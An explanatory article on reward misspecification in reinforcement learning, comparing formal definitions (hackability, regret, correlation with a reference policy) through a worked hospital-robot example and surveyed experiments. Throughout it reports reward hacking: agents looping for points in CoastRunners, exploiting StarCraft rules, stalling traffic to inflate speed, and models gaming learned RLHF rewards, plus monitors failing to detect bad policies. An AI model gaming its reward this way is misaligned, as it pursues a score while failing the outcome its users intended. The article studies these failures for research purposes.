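# Reward misspecification in AI systems: how to define a misspecified objective and what counts as resolving one

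## What a reward function is for and how one can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a system, called the agent, learns how to act by pursuing a numerical score. The reward function is the rule that sets the score. It gives a number to each situation the agent can be in, or to each action it can take there, and the agent looks for the behaviour that earns the highest total. A person, here called the user (some papers say designer or human), has to write the rule or supply the judgements from which a machine learns it. The user usually cares about an outcome, such as a parcel delivered or a race won, rather than the score itself. A reward function is misspecified when pursuing it brings about something other than what the user wanted.

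That description leaves open what to compare the reward against, and researchers disagree about it. The disagreement is easiest to see in a small worked example, which needs some setup first.

### States, policies and value

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$ that give the chance of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, a reward function $R$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a start state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) uses the term "domain" for everything in the model except the reward. The term is useful because a user can hold false beliefs about the domain and still be clear about what they want.

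Suppose a hospital robot carries supplies to a ward. A nurse writes its reward function, which gives 1 for reaching the ward and 0 everywhere else. The discount factor is 0.9 per move, so a reward that arrives after $t$ moves is multiplied by $0.9^t$. The nurse knows of one route, a corridor that takes four moves. The robot can also open the door to a sterile room and cross the room, which takes two moves.

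A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each state, and here only two policies matter, one for each route. The value of a policy $\pi$ is its expected discounted return, that is, the rewards it can expect to collect, each shrunk according to how late it comes:

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \dots\big]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action after $t$ moves, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that can happen under the policy $\pi$.

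The route through the corridor has a value of $0.9^4 = 0.656$, and the route through the sterile room has a value of $0.9^2 = 0.81$. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value, so several can tie. Here the optimal policy takes the robot through the sterile room.

The same value has a second form, on which much of the theory relies. The occupancy frequency of a policy is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in a given state taking a given action:

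$$x^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\big(p_0 + \gamma p_1 + \gamma^2 p_2 + \dots\big)$$

Each $p_t$ is the probability that, after $t$ moves under the policy, the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies add up to 1. If we let the robot rest in a final state after the delivery, its frequencies, summed over actions, are as follows.

| State | Corridor route | Sterile-room route |
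| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Corridor (three stretches) | 0.244 | 0 |
| Sterile room | 0 | 0.090 |
| Ward | 0.066 | 0.081 |
| Delivery finished | 0.590 | 0.729 |

Grouping the rewards in the return by where the agent earns them, and not by when, gives

$$V^\pi = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} x^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

A policy's value is therefore the sum of reward times occupancy, multiplied by a constant. The constant is 10 in this example, so the corridor's value is 10 × 0.0656 = 0.656. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) normalises occupancy as above and scales the return to match, which removes the constant. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) counts discounted visits without the factor $1-\gamma$, as do the linear programs of Mechergui and Sreedharan, so the frequencies add up to 10 here. The ranking of policies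 is the same under either convention, and so is the set of states a policy ever visits.

In this form, the reward assigns a number to each state and action. The domain determines how often an agent can be in each state and take each action there. The same reward can therefore favor the corridor in the building the nurse has in mind and the sterile room in the building where the robot works.

### The task, the proxy and the true reward

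*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates choosing a task from designing a reward that conveys it. In its thought experiment, Alice thinks of something she would like Bob, a learning agent, to do, then constructs a reward to get him to do it. The paper suggests treating reward only as a way to convey the task, not as a definition of it. A task can involve more than reaching a goal. In a grid with a goal square and a fire square, "reach the goal as quickly as possible" fixes the best behaviour but doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still, and Alice may care about that. The paper also proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the current step and not on the history.

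Besides defining a task, rewards can help an agent learn it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts from researchers whose systems surprised them, gives an example from the dungeon game NetHack. The game's final achievement is so rare that a reward for it alone teaches an agent nothing. Developers therefore commonly train agents on the game score, which rises when they kill monsters and collect gold along the way. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters there. A high reward for a state is thus weak evidence that the user wants the agent in that state, since the reward may be there only to guide learning.

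Much of the literature describes the gap between task and reward using two reward functions. The proxy reward is the one the agent receives, and the true reward, usually unwritten, fully captures what the user wants. In a traffic simulation that Laidlaw and colleagues study, the proxy is the average speed of the vehicles, and the true reward is the negative of total commuting time. Training today's language models depends on proxies throughout. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), people's real preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, so developers train on scores that they build from human ratings, other models' ratings or automatic checks.

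Suppose that the nurse's true reward also subtracts 1 for entering the sterile room. The robot enters it on its first move, so the penalty is discounted to 0.9 and the short cut is worth $0.81 - 0.9 = -0.09$. The corridor is still worth 0.656. If the robot crosses the sterile room, it does well on the proxy but badly on the true reward, which researchers call reward hacking. If the penalty were below about 0.17, the short cut would be the better route under the true reward too, and the nurse's omission would do no harm.

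Imperfect proxies do not always lead to reward hacking in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers hand-built faulty proxies for a range of environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

### How a reward goes wrong

The simplest failure is that the user leaves something out. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer who expects her robot to meet only grass and dirt paths. Her reward favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which the reward does not account for, and drives into it. But an omission can also be harmless. Skalse and colleagues consider a cleaning robot in a house where an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen are each worth 1 when clean. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a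 better one. But a reward that counts only the attic ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, although the pair is worth twice as much. Such errors occur when the omitted rooms are together worth more than a room on the list.

Users also write wrong rewards because they hold false beliefs about the agent or the world. Mechergui and Sreedharan give a simple example in which an agent has two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who mixes up the switches may write a reward that they expect to send the agent to the safe state but that actually sends it to the unsafe one. Such beliefs cause many omissions, because people don't penalise what they think cannot happen. Dharna and colleagues report real examples. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter,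 because the physics engine let agents propel themselves even when they weren't on the ground. Another team, looking for varied ways of walking, assumed that a humanoid robot could not move forward without its feet ever touching the floor. Once they removed the rule that ended a trial when the torso dropped too low, the robot fell over and glided along on its hips.

Someone can know all the facts and still misjudge what a reward will produce. The designers of a StarCraft II training environment rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some units' shields regrow, so instead of finishing those units off, the agents let the shields recover and then attacked again. Shield regrowth is an ordinary rule of StarCraft, which suggests that the designers erred more in predicting the agents' behavior than in understanding the game. The best-known case is the boat-racing game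 CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared, and it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without completing the course.

Finally, a reward function can be wrong because of a mistake in writing it down, such as a bug in the code or a number on the wrong line. Mechergui and Sreedharan exclude these mistakes and say earlier work found that misspecification is frequent even without them.

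The boundaries between these failures are not sharp, because the classification can depend on how the developers fix the problem. Dharna and colleagues describe other StarCraft agents that learned to run out of the area in which the training program controlled them. The game's built-in AI, a competent player, then took over and fought for them, and their rewards went up. The developers changed the boundary of the area, and *AI Finds A Way* classifies the case as a flaw of the environment. It adds that the case would have been classified as a flaw of the reward if the developers had instead penalised the handover.

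The hospital robot example has the same ambiguity. Above, the nurse does not know that the robot can open the sterile room. Another nurse might know this but not think of the room when writing the reward. A third might think of it but conclude that a reward for arriving does not depend on the route, forgetting that the discount makes arriving in two moves worth more than arriving in four. A fourth might write the penalty correctly, but a software bug might remove it. All four robots have the same reward function and cross the same room, so neither the reward nor the behaviour shows which mistake occurred. The sensible remedy still depends on the mistake, and could be explaining the discount to the third nurse or fixing the fourth nurse's code.

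Reward functions are still hard to get right when a machine writes them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, asked a language model to write rewards for setting pandemic lockdowns, giving insulin to diabetes patients and driving on a highway. They chose one reward as the true one for each task and measured how closely the model's reward matched its ranking of 500 sample runs. Giving the model an extremely detailed description of the true reward often produced no better match than giving it no description. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examines two systems that generate rewards automatically, Eureka and URDP, on 20 tasks in which a robot hand manipulates objects. Agents gamed 10.4 percent of Eureka's rewards and 4.7 percent of URDP's, collecting high reward while failing the task. A further 21.2 and 12.6 percent,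 respectively, gave no useful learning signal. These should be counted separately, because a reward can be impossible to learn from and still have the right optimal policy. Both papers present their own methods as improvements, so their figures for rival methods call for some caution, but the results are consistent with the older anecdotes.

### What is wrong with the nurse's reward?

The nurse's reward has no fault in the building she has in mind, where the corridor is the only way to the ward and the robot takes it. But the same reward sends the robot through the sterile room in the building where it actually works. The literature contains three accounts of what exactly is wrong with the reward.

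- The reward disagrees with a true reward, since it puts the short cut above the corridor and the true reward puts it below. This is the approach of Skalse and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues likewise call a proxy misspecified when it fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference.
- The reward is sound evidence of what the nurse wants in the building she was thinking of, and the mistake is to have the robot follow it literally in a building she was not thinking of, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue.
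- The reward is misspecified because an optimal policy for it, in the robot's actual domain, breaks something the nurse expected, namely that the robot would stay out of the sterile room; this is the definition of Mechergui and Sreedharan.

The two comparisons can give different results even in this small case. Comparing the nurse's reward with a true reward requires a penalty for entering the sterile room, and if that penalty were 0.1, nothing would be wrong. Comparing the robot's behavior with the nurse's expectation that it never enters requires no penalty, and any entry counts as a failure.

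The choice of definition also determines what counts as a fix. Mechergui and Sreedharan write that they know of no earlier work that clearly defines either a misspecified objective or its successful resolution. The first claim is debatable, because Skalse and colleagues had formalised reward hacking two years earlier. The second has more force, because nobody can claim that a method fixes misspecification without first defining a fix. Suppose that an engineer locks the sterile room. The robot now takes the corridor and the nurse is content, but the reward function is unchanged, so whether the engineer has fixed the misspecification depends on the definition.

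Experiments face the same problem because they measure success in different ways. Laidlaw and colleagues judge a method by how much true reward the trained agent earns, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues by how well two rankings of sample runs agree, and Mechergui and Sreedharan by the number of expectations the agent violates. A method can do well on one of these measures and fail on another. For example, a reward could rank 500 sample journeys exactly as the true reward does, except that it moves the worst, a trip through the sterile room, to the top. The rank correlation that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use would still be 0.992 out of 1, but a robot that picked the top-ranked journey would go through the sterile room.

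## Misspecification as disagreement with a true reward

One misplaced journey can send the robot the wrong way, so we need to know how closely a proxy must agree with the true reward before it is safe to pursue. Skalse and colleagues require that the proxy never disagree with the true reward about which of two policies is better. Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the proxy track the true reward on behaviour that people have already seen, and they then limit how far the agent may depart from that behaviour.

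Both answers start from a comparison with a true reward, and there is a good case for starting there. A true reward gives a value to every policy, including those nobody has thought of, so the comparison covers the robot that glides along on its hips as well as the robot that walks. The comparison can show how bad an error is, and it does not depend on what the user believed when writing the proxy. It also makes experiments possible, since researchers can choose a true reward for a simulated task, hide it from the agent and measure how much of it the agent earns.

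### Hackable pairs of rewards

Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the value of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$. Skalse and colleagues call the pair hackable, relative to a domain and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If there are no such policies, the pair of reward functions is unhackable. A change of policy that raises the proxy value then never lowers the true value, though it may leave it the same. The definition covers all pairs of policies, not only optimal ones, because learning algorithms often stop well short of the optimum and nobody can predict their path.

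Their cleaning robot example shows how easily a sensible proxy fails. As described earlier, omitting one of three equally valuable rooms is safe, but omitting two is not. Another natural shortcut is to ignore differences in importance. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that simply counts clean rooms is unhackable with respect to the true reward, because any two rooms are worth at least 2.5 and no single room is worth more than 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and the bedroom has a higher proxy value than cleaning only the kitchen (2 against 1) but a lower true value (2.5 against 3).

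Designers usually intend a proxy to be a simpler version of what they want. Skalse and colleagues therefore define a special case, simplification, in which the proxy turns at least one difference into a tie but never reverses an ordering or breaks a tie. With the kitchen at 2, the eight possible sets of clean rooms have eight different true values, from 0 to 4.5. Counting rooms is a simplification because it merges these values into four levels in the same order. The proxy that leaves out one of three equally valuable rooms is not a simplification, because it breaks a tie. If it leaves out the kitchen, for example, it values a clean attic at 1 and a clean kitchen at 0, although the two tie under the true reward.

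So far the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but suppose it can also toss a coin to decide. All rooms are again worth 1, and the proxy leaves out the kitchen. One policy cleans only the attic. Another always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic if the coin lands heads. The attic-only policy has the higher proxy value (1 against 0.5) but the lower true value (1 against 1.5). The proxy and the true reward were an unhackable pair, and they have become hackable because the robot has more ways to behave. Counting rooms becomes hackable in the same way when the kitchen is worth 2. Cleaning the attic every day gives a count of 1 and a true value of 1, while cleaning the kitchen nine days in ten gives 0.9 and 1.8.

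### Why randomness rules out almost every proxy

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (which may choose actions at random), two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The reason is that value is linear in occupancy. Treat a reward as a list of numbers, one for each state and action, and a policy's occupancies as another list of the same length. When the agent changes its policy, its occupancies change by some list $d$, and its value changes by the sum of reward times $d$, written $R\cdot d$. Remove from each reward any part that no change of policy can affect, such as a constant added everywhere, and scale what is left to length 1. If the two rewards still differ, choose the change $d = R_1 - R_2$. Then

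$$R_1\cdot d = 1 - R_1\cdot R_2 > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_2\cdot d = R_1\cdot R_2 - 1 < 0$$

A step in this direction, however small, raises the value under one reward and lowers it under the other. The pair is therefore hackable if the agent can make small changes to its occupancies in every direction.

It is not obvious that it can, because mixing action probabilities is not the same as mixing policies. In a hallway, an agent that picks left or right once and keeps going behaves differently from one that picks again at every step. Skalse and colleagues prove a lemma showing that if a set of policies contains every small adjustment of some policy's action probabilities, the matching set of occupancies contains every small adjustment of that policy's occupancy. Considering only policies that come close to the best proxy value, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not avoid the result,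 because both sets still contain small adjustments in every direction and the lemma covers them too.

Finite sets of policies, such as the deterministic policies of a finite domain, are different because they have gaps, so a small change to a policy can lead outside the set. For any finite set in which at least two policies have different occupancies, Skalse and colleagues show that every true reward has a proxy that is unhackable, not constant and not equivalent to it. The proof gradually rotates the true reward until it is about to reverse the order of some pair of policies. At that point the pair ties, and the rotated reward's ordering differs from the original only by ties. Simplifications are harder to find. One always exists if no two policies tie under the true reward, but there may be few choices of which policies to merge. A domain with two states and two actions has four deterministic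 policies, and rewards can produce only 12 of their 24 possible orderings. In one of the 12, a simplification can merge the two worst policies but not the two in the middle.

The finite case is less reassuring in practice than in theory. Many learning algorithms adjust action probabilities gradually, so the agent passes through the stochastic policies to which the impossibility result applies.

### Changes that leave the ordering alone

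Two rewards can look very different and still order all policies identically. Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number. In a task that never ends, adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to every value. A less obvious case is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. The designer picks any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole run, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so nearly everything cancels:

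$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every policy begins in the same start state, so every value shifts by the same amount.

Suppose a developer wants to encourage the hospital robot to try the corridor, and sets the potential to 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The robot receives 0.9 on entering the corridor, loses 0.1 on each of the two moves within it and loses 1 on leaving. After discounting, the total is 0.9 − 0.09 − 0.081 − 0.729 = 0. By contrast, a plain bonus of 0.07 for each of the three stretches of corridor raises the value of that route from 0.656 to 0.827, above the short cut's 0.81, and so changes what the robot does. The points for killing monsters in NetHack are a plain bonus of this kind, since they are never subtracted later.

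Comparing two rewards number by number is therefore a poor test, because a small difference may change which policy is best, while a large one may be harmless shaping.

### Regret

Hackability is a yes-or-no matter. To say how much harm a proxy does, theorists use regret, the value that an agent gives up by following one policy when a better one was available:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_R(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi') - J_R(\pi)$$

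On this version, a proxy is more misspecified the more regret its optimal policies have under the true reward. In the hospital, where the nurse's true reward subtracts 1 for entering the sterile room, the robot's short cut has a regret of 0.656 + 0.09 = 0.746. With a penalty of 0.2, the short cut would be worth 0.63 and its regret would be 0.026, and with a penalty of 0.1 it would have no regret.

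Low regret and unhackability are separate properties. Brown and colleagues call a policy value-aligned if its true value is close to optimal in every state, and Skalse and colleagues note that neither this definition nor their own definition of unhackability implies the other. For example, a constant proxy is unhackable against any true reward because it gives every policy the same value, but an agent trained on it may learn any policy, including the worst one under the true reward.

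A reward learned from data can have a small average error on examples, which is how developers usually judge it, and still lead to a large regret. Suppose a model learns the nurse's reward from recorded trips, one in a hundred of which went through the sterile room, and gets everything right except the penalty. A robot on the short cut spends 0.09 of its discounted time in the sterile room, so the room makes up 0.0009 of the data, and the model's mean squared error is 0.0009. A robot that optimises this reward takes the short cut on every trip and has a regret of 0.746. If only one recorded trip in ten thousand had gone that way, the error would be a hundred times smaller and the regret just as large. This is because the error is averaged over the places visited in the recorded trips, and the optimised policy goes through the sterile room far more often than those trips did.

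Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove general results of this kind in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For a given distribution of data, a low enough expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic distributions under which the optimised policy can still have high regret, and similar problems persist when developers keep the policy close to a known one. In the hospital example, with one recorded short cut in a hundred and no other mistakes in the model, an error below about 0.000026 would be safe because the missing penalty would be too small to matter, but no single threshold is safe for every set of recordings.

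*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward to people's judgements and then train a language model on it. The paper models the learned reward as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious feature that raters happened to favour. In a small example, the reward looked predictive before training, but training lowered the share of acceptable answers.

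### Nine bad proxies

Theorems about what could happen don't show how often it happens. The figure of five settings in nine comes from an experiment by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task, they fixed a true reward and built one or more faulty proxies, which they sorted by type of fault. They then trained agents on the proxies and scored the agents on the true reward.

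| Kind of fault | What is wrong | Proxies | True reward fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misweighting | The right concerns with the wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological | A different measure stands in for the same concern | 4 | 3 |
| Scope | The measure covers only part of the area or time | 1 | 1 |

To see what happens as agents become more capable, Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand depending on the task. In the five bad cases, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of the five, the true reward dropped suddenly at some size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. In one traffic task, where cars joined a motorway from a slip road, the proxy rewarded high average speed instead of short commutes. Small networks learned to merge while slowing the other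 cars slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged, which kept the more numerous cars on the motorway moving fast but left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck.

Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving with as little shooting as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and so passed more checkpoints, which earn points. Another Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. It is one of the four harmless proxies in the table, but training on it for longer eventually lowered the true reward. Whether a proxy appears harmful can therefore depend on which aspect of capability the researchers vary.

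Pan and colleagues chose the proxies in order to study failure, so the five-in-nine figure is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. Four or fewer proxies of each kind are also too few to compare the kinds. The more durable result is that hacking occurred even where the proxy had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, which Pan and colleagues measured over 30 runs of an agent. Only the speed proxy on the merging motorway had a negative correlation.

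They also tested whether a monitor could spot bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, which people had checked and found acceptable. Each of their detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks. The trusted policy nevertheless proved useful.

### Correlation under a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition on such a policy, which they call the base policy. They argue that a good definition must exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies and must set a threshold that separates hacked results from mediocre ones. For example, an agent trained on the negative of the true reward will do terribly, but nobody would call that hacking. The base policy helps meet both requirements. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the base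 policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy that optimises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

This matches how people choose proxies. Among human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Human drivers almost never park permanently on a slip road, so people who observe them have no reason to expect that an optimiser will.

The definition also leads to a guarantee. Let $P$ and $T$ be the proxy and the true reward in standardised units, which means subtracting each reward's average under the reference policy and dividing by its standard deviation there. The average of $P\times T$ under the reference policy is then $r$, and we can split the true reward into a part that the proxy captures and a part that it misses:

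$$T = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;U$$

Here $U$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and no correlation with $P$. Now take a new policy $\pi$. For each state and action, let $w = x^\pi/x^{\text{ref}} - 1$, which is positive where the new policy goes more often than the reference and negative where it goes less often. The average of $w^2$ under the reference policy is the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The new policy's gain over the reference, under any standardised reward, is the reference average of $w$ times that reward. Applying this to both sides of the split gives

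$$\text{true gain} = r\times\text{proxy gain} + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[wU]$$

Nobody knows the last average, because $U$ is exactly what the proxy misses. But the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits it to between $-\sqrt{\chi^2}$ and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and so

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; r\times\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$$

Laidlaw and colleagues state a similar bound, $\tfrac{1}{r}\big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}\big)$, which comes from splitting the proxy instead of the true reward. Both bounds require that the new policy go only where the reference policy sometimes goes, since otherwise the divergence is infinite.

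Laidlaw and colleagues recommend training the agent on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with a larger penalty for a weaker correlation. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), estimates the divergence with a second neural network trained to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the reference policy's.

Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but it compares action probabilities instead of occupancies and uses the KL divergence instead of the chi-squared divergence. Comparing actions is the same as comparing occupancies for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not in longer tasks, where small changes in each action can add up. For example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step is almost identical to the reference policy action by action, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy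 range. The choice of divergence matters because chi-squared penalises behaviour that is very rare under the reference policy much more heavily than KL does.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on three tasks from Pan and colleagues and on RLHF. For RLHF, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

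| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than its reference policy, so all four settings meet the definition of hacking. With the occupancy penalty, every agent did better than its reference policy. The penalised agents closed more than four fifths of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward in traffic and glucose, but only about a ninth of it in the pandemic task. In RLHF, the difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread between runs of the KL version. These results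 somewhat overstate what a developer could achieve, because choosing the best penalty strength requires the true reward, which a developer doesn't have.

### Preparing for the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, take the same definition further. They consider every reward whose correlation with the proxy is $r$ and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them, a max-min problem. In standardised units, the worst case for a given policy is

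$$r\times\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - (\text{proxy gain})^2}$$

The penalty is smaller than in the bound derived above because part of the change in behaviour goes towards raising the proxy. $U$ is uncorrelated with the proxy, so that part cannot do hidden damage.

The formula is easier to read in terms of angles. Let $r$ be the cosine of the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and let proxy gain divided by $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ be the cosine of the angle between the change in behaviour and the proxy. In the worst case the two angles add up, and improvement is certain only if their sum is less than 90 degrees. With a correlation of 0.9, the first angle is 26 degrees, so the second must be less than 64. With a correlation of 0.4, the first is 66 degrees, so the second must be less than 24. A little algebra shows that the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues is positive under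 the same condition. The formula and the bound are therefore equivalent as tests of whether a finished policy beats the reference policy, and differ only as targets for training.

In experiments on the same four tasks and a small gridworld, the max-min agents had better worst-case returns than ORPO's agents and remained competitive on the true reward. The first result is hardly surprising, because the method maximises worst-case return. A test in the traffic and pandemic tasks is more informative. Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several levels of correlation, and the max-min agents had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels. Some of the advantage over ORPO came from training the second network for longer. The original ORPO had trained it too little, so its agents still visited places that the reference policy never visits,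 and longer training improved ORPO as well.

A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and headway in traffic. It does better when this assumption holds, but loses its advantage when the true reward includes a feature that the designers left out. This is a serious limitation because a missing feature is one of the most common faults in a reward.

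### The hospital robot under both definitions

If the corridor and the short cut are the only behaviours available, the nurse's reward and her true reward form a hackable pair, because they order the two routes differently. With a penalty of 0.1 they order the routes identically, so the pair is unhackable. Adding another behaviour can make it hackable again. Suppose the robot can also stop for one move in an alcove before it crosses the sterile room. It then arrives after three moves, which gives a proxy value of 0.729. The penalty falls on the second move and reduces the value by 0.081, so the true value is 0.648. The corridor is worth 0.656 under both rewards. The delayed short cut is therefore better than the corridor under the proxy but worse under the true reward, which makes the pair hackable even though the proxy's optimal policy is still optimal under the true reward.

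The definition of Laidlaw and colleagues requires a reference policy. We can use that of a porter who takes the corridor on 99 trips in 100 and the short cut on the other. With the full penalty of 1, this policy has a true value of 0.649. The robot that optimises the nurse's reward always takes the short cut and has a true value of −0.09, so it is hacking. Yet the correlation between the two rewards under the porter's policy is 0.993, because the porter spends less than a thousandth of the discounted time in the sterile room.

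Since these rewards depend only on the state, we can compute the divergence from state occupancies alone, and it is 9.1. The short cut's proxy gain is 0.061 in standardised units. The bound then implies a true gain of at least −0.301. The actual gain is −0.296, so the bound is nearly exact here. An agent trained with the recommended penalty would copy the porter's mix of routes. It would avoid hacking but would not improve on the porter, and it would still cross the sterile room once in a hundred trips, although never crossing would be worth slightly more.

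With the milder penalty of 0.1, the correlation rises to 0.99993 and the max-min bound for the short cut becomes positive, which is correct because the short cut is better at that penalty. The bound changes sign at a penalty just under 0.169, very close to the true break-even point of 0.171. But getting the right answer from the bound requires knowing the correlation to about four decimal places. Rounded to two places, the correlation is 0.99 in the harmful case and 1.00 in the harmless one. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to judge how bad it is to enter a room that the porter almost never enters.

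### Objections and replies

Laidlaw and colleagues object that unhackability is far too strict, since it rules out practically every proxy anyone would use. Skalse and colleagues largely accept this. They call their own definition arguably too strict, mainly because it is symmetric. It counts behaviour with low proxy value and high true value as a disagreement, although an agent is unlikely to stumble on such behaviour. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes will not happen to solve climate change. They suggest ignoring disagreements below some size, such as the one in the alcove, where the true values differ by only 0.008. Another suggestion is to weight disagreements by how likely the agent is to meet them in training.

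The objection shows that unhackability is a poor test of whether a reward is misspecified, because nearly every reward fails it and so it cannot guide a designer. But the theorem still holds. Designers who hope to write a reward for a narrow task that stays harmless however an agent optimises it can do so only if the reward ranks every policy as their broader values do. Skalse and colleagues conclude that people should use learned rewards to produce a policy under controlled conditions, then check the policy before deployment.

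The approach of Laidlaw and colleagues has the opposite weakness, because its result depends on the reference policy. If the porter never opens the sterile room, the two rewards agree everywhere the porter goes and their correlation is exactly 1, whatever the penalty. The bound then gives no guarantee about the short cut. If the porter always takes the short cut, the correlation is 0.72 and the robot that does the same is not hacking, because it does no worse than the porter. The reward and the robot's behaviour are the same in both cases. A similar dependence may explain why two published results differ. Laidlaw and colleagues found that average speed tracks commuting time well under a model of human driving, whereas Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation for their speed proxy across runs of their own trained agents.

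One reply is that developers seldom choose the reference policy arbitrarily. It is usually current practice, such as ordinary human driving or the language model before RLHF, and it is worth knowing whether a new system improves on that. This is a fair defence of the threshold but a weaker one of the correlation, which nobody can calculate without the true reward. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose $r$. They searched for the value that gave the best worst-case return, and arrived at values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

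All these comparisons assume a true reward, but whether one exists is disputed. The experiments show how much depends on which reward the researchers treat as true. In the glucose task, Pan and colleagues made the patient's health risk the proxy and the cost of treatment the true reward, from the viewpoint of a patient who cannot afford much insulin. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with the roles reversed, so that cost was the proxy and health the true reward. Both choices are defensible, but the same behaviour may count as reward hacking in one paper and as good performance in the other. In the RLHF setting, Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on their "true" reward, because they found that a model could hack that too with enough optimisation.

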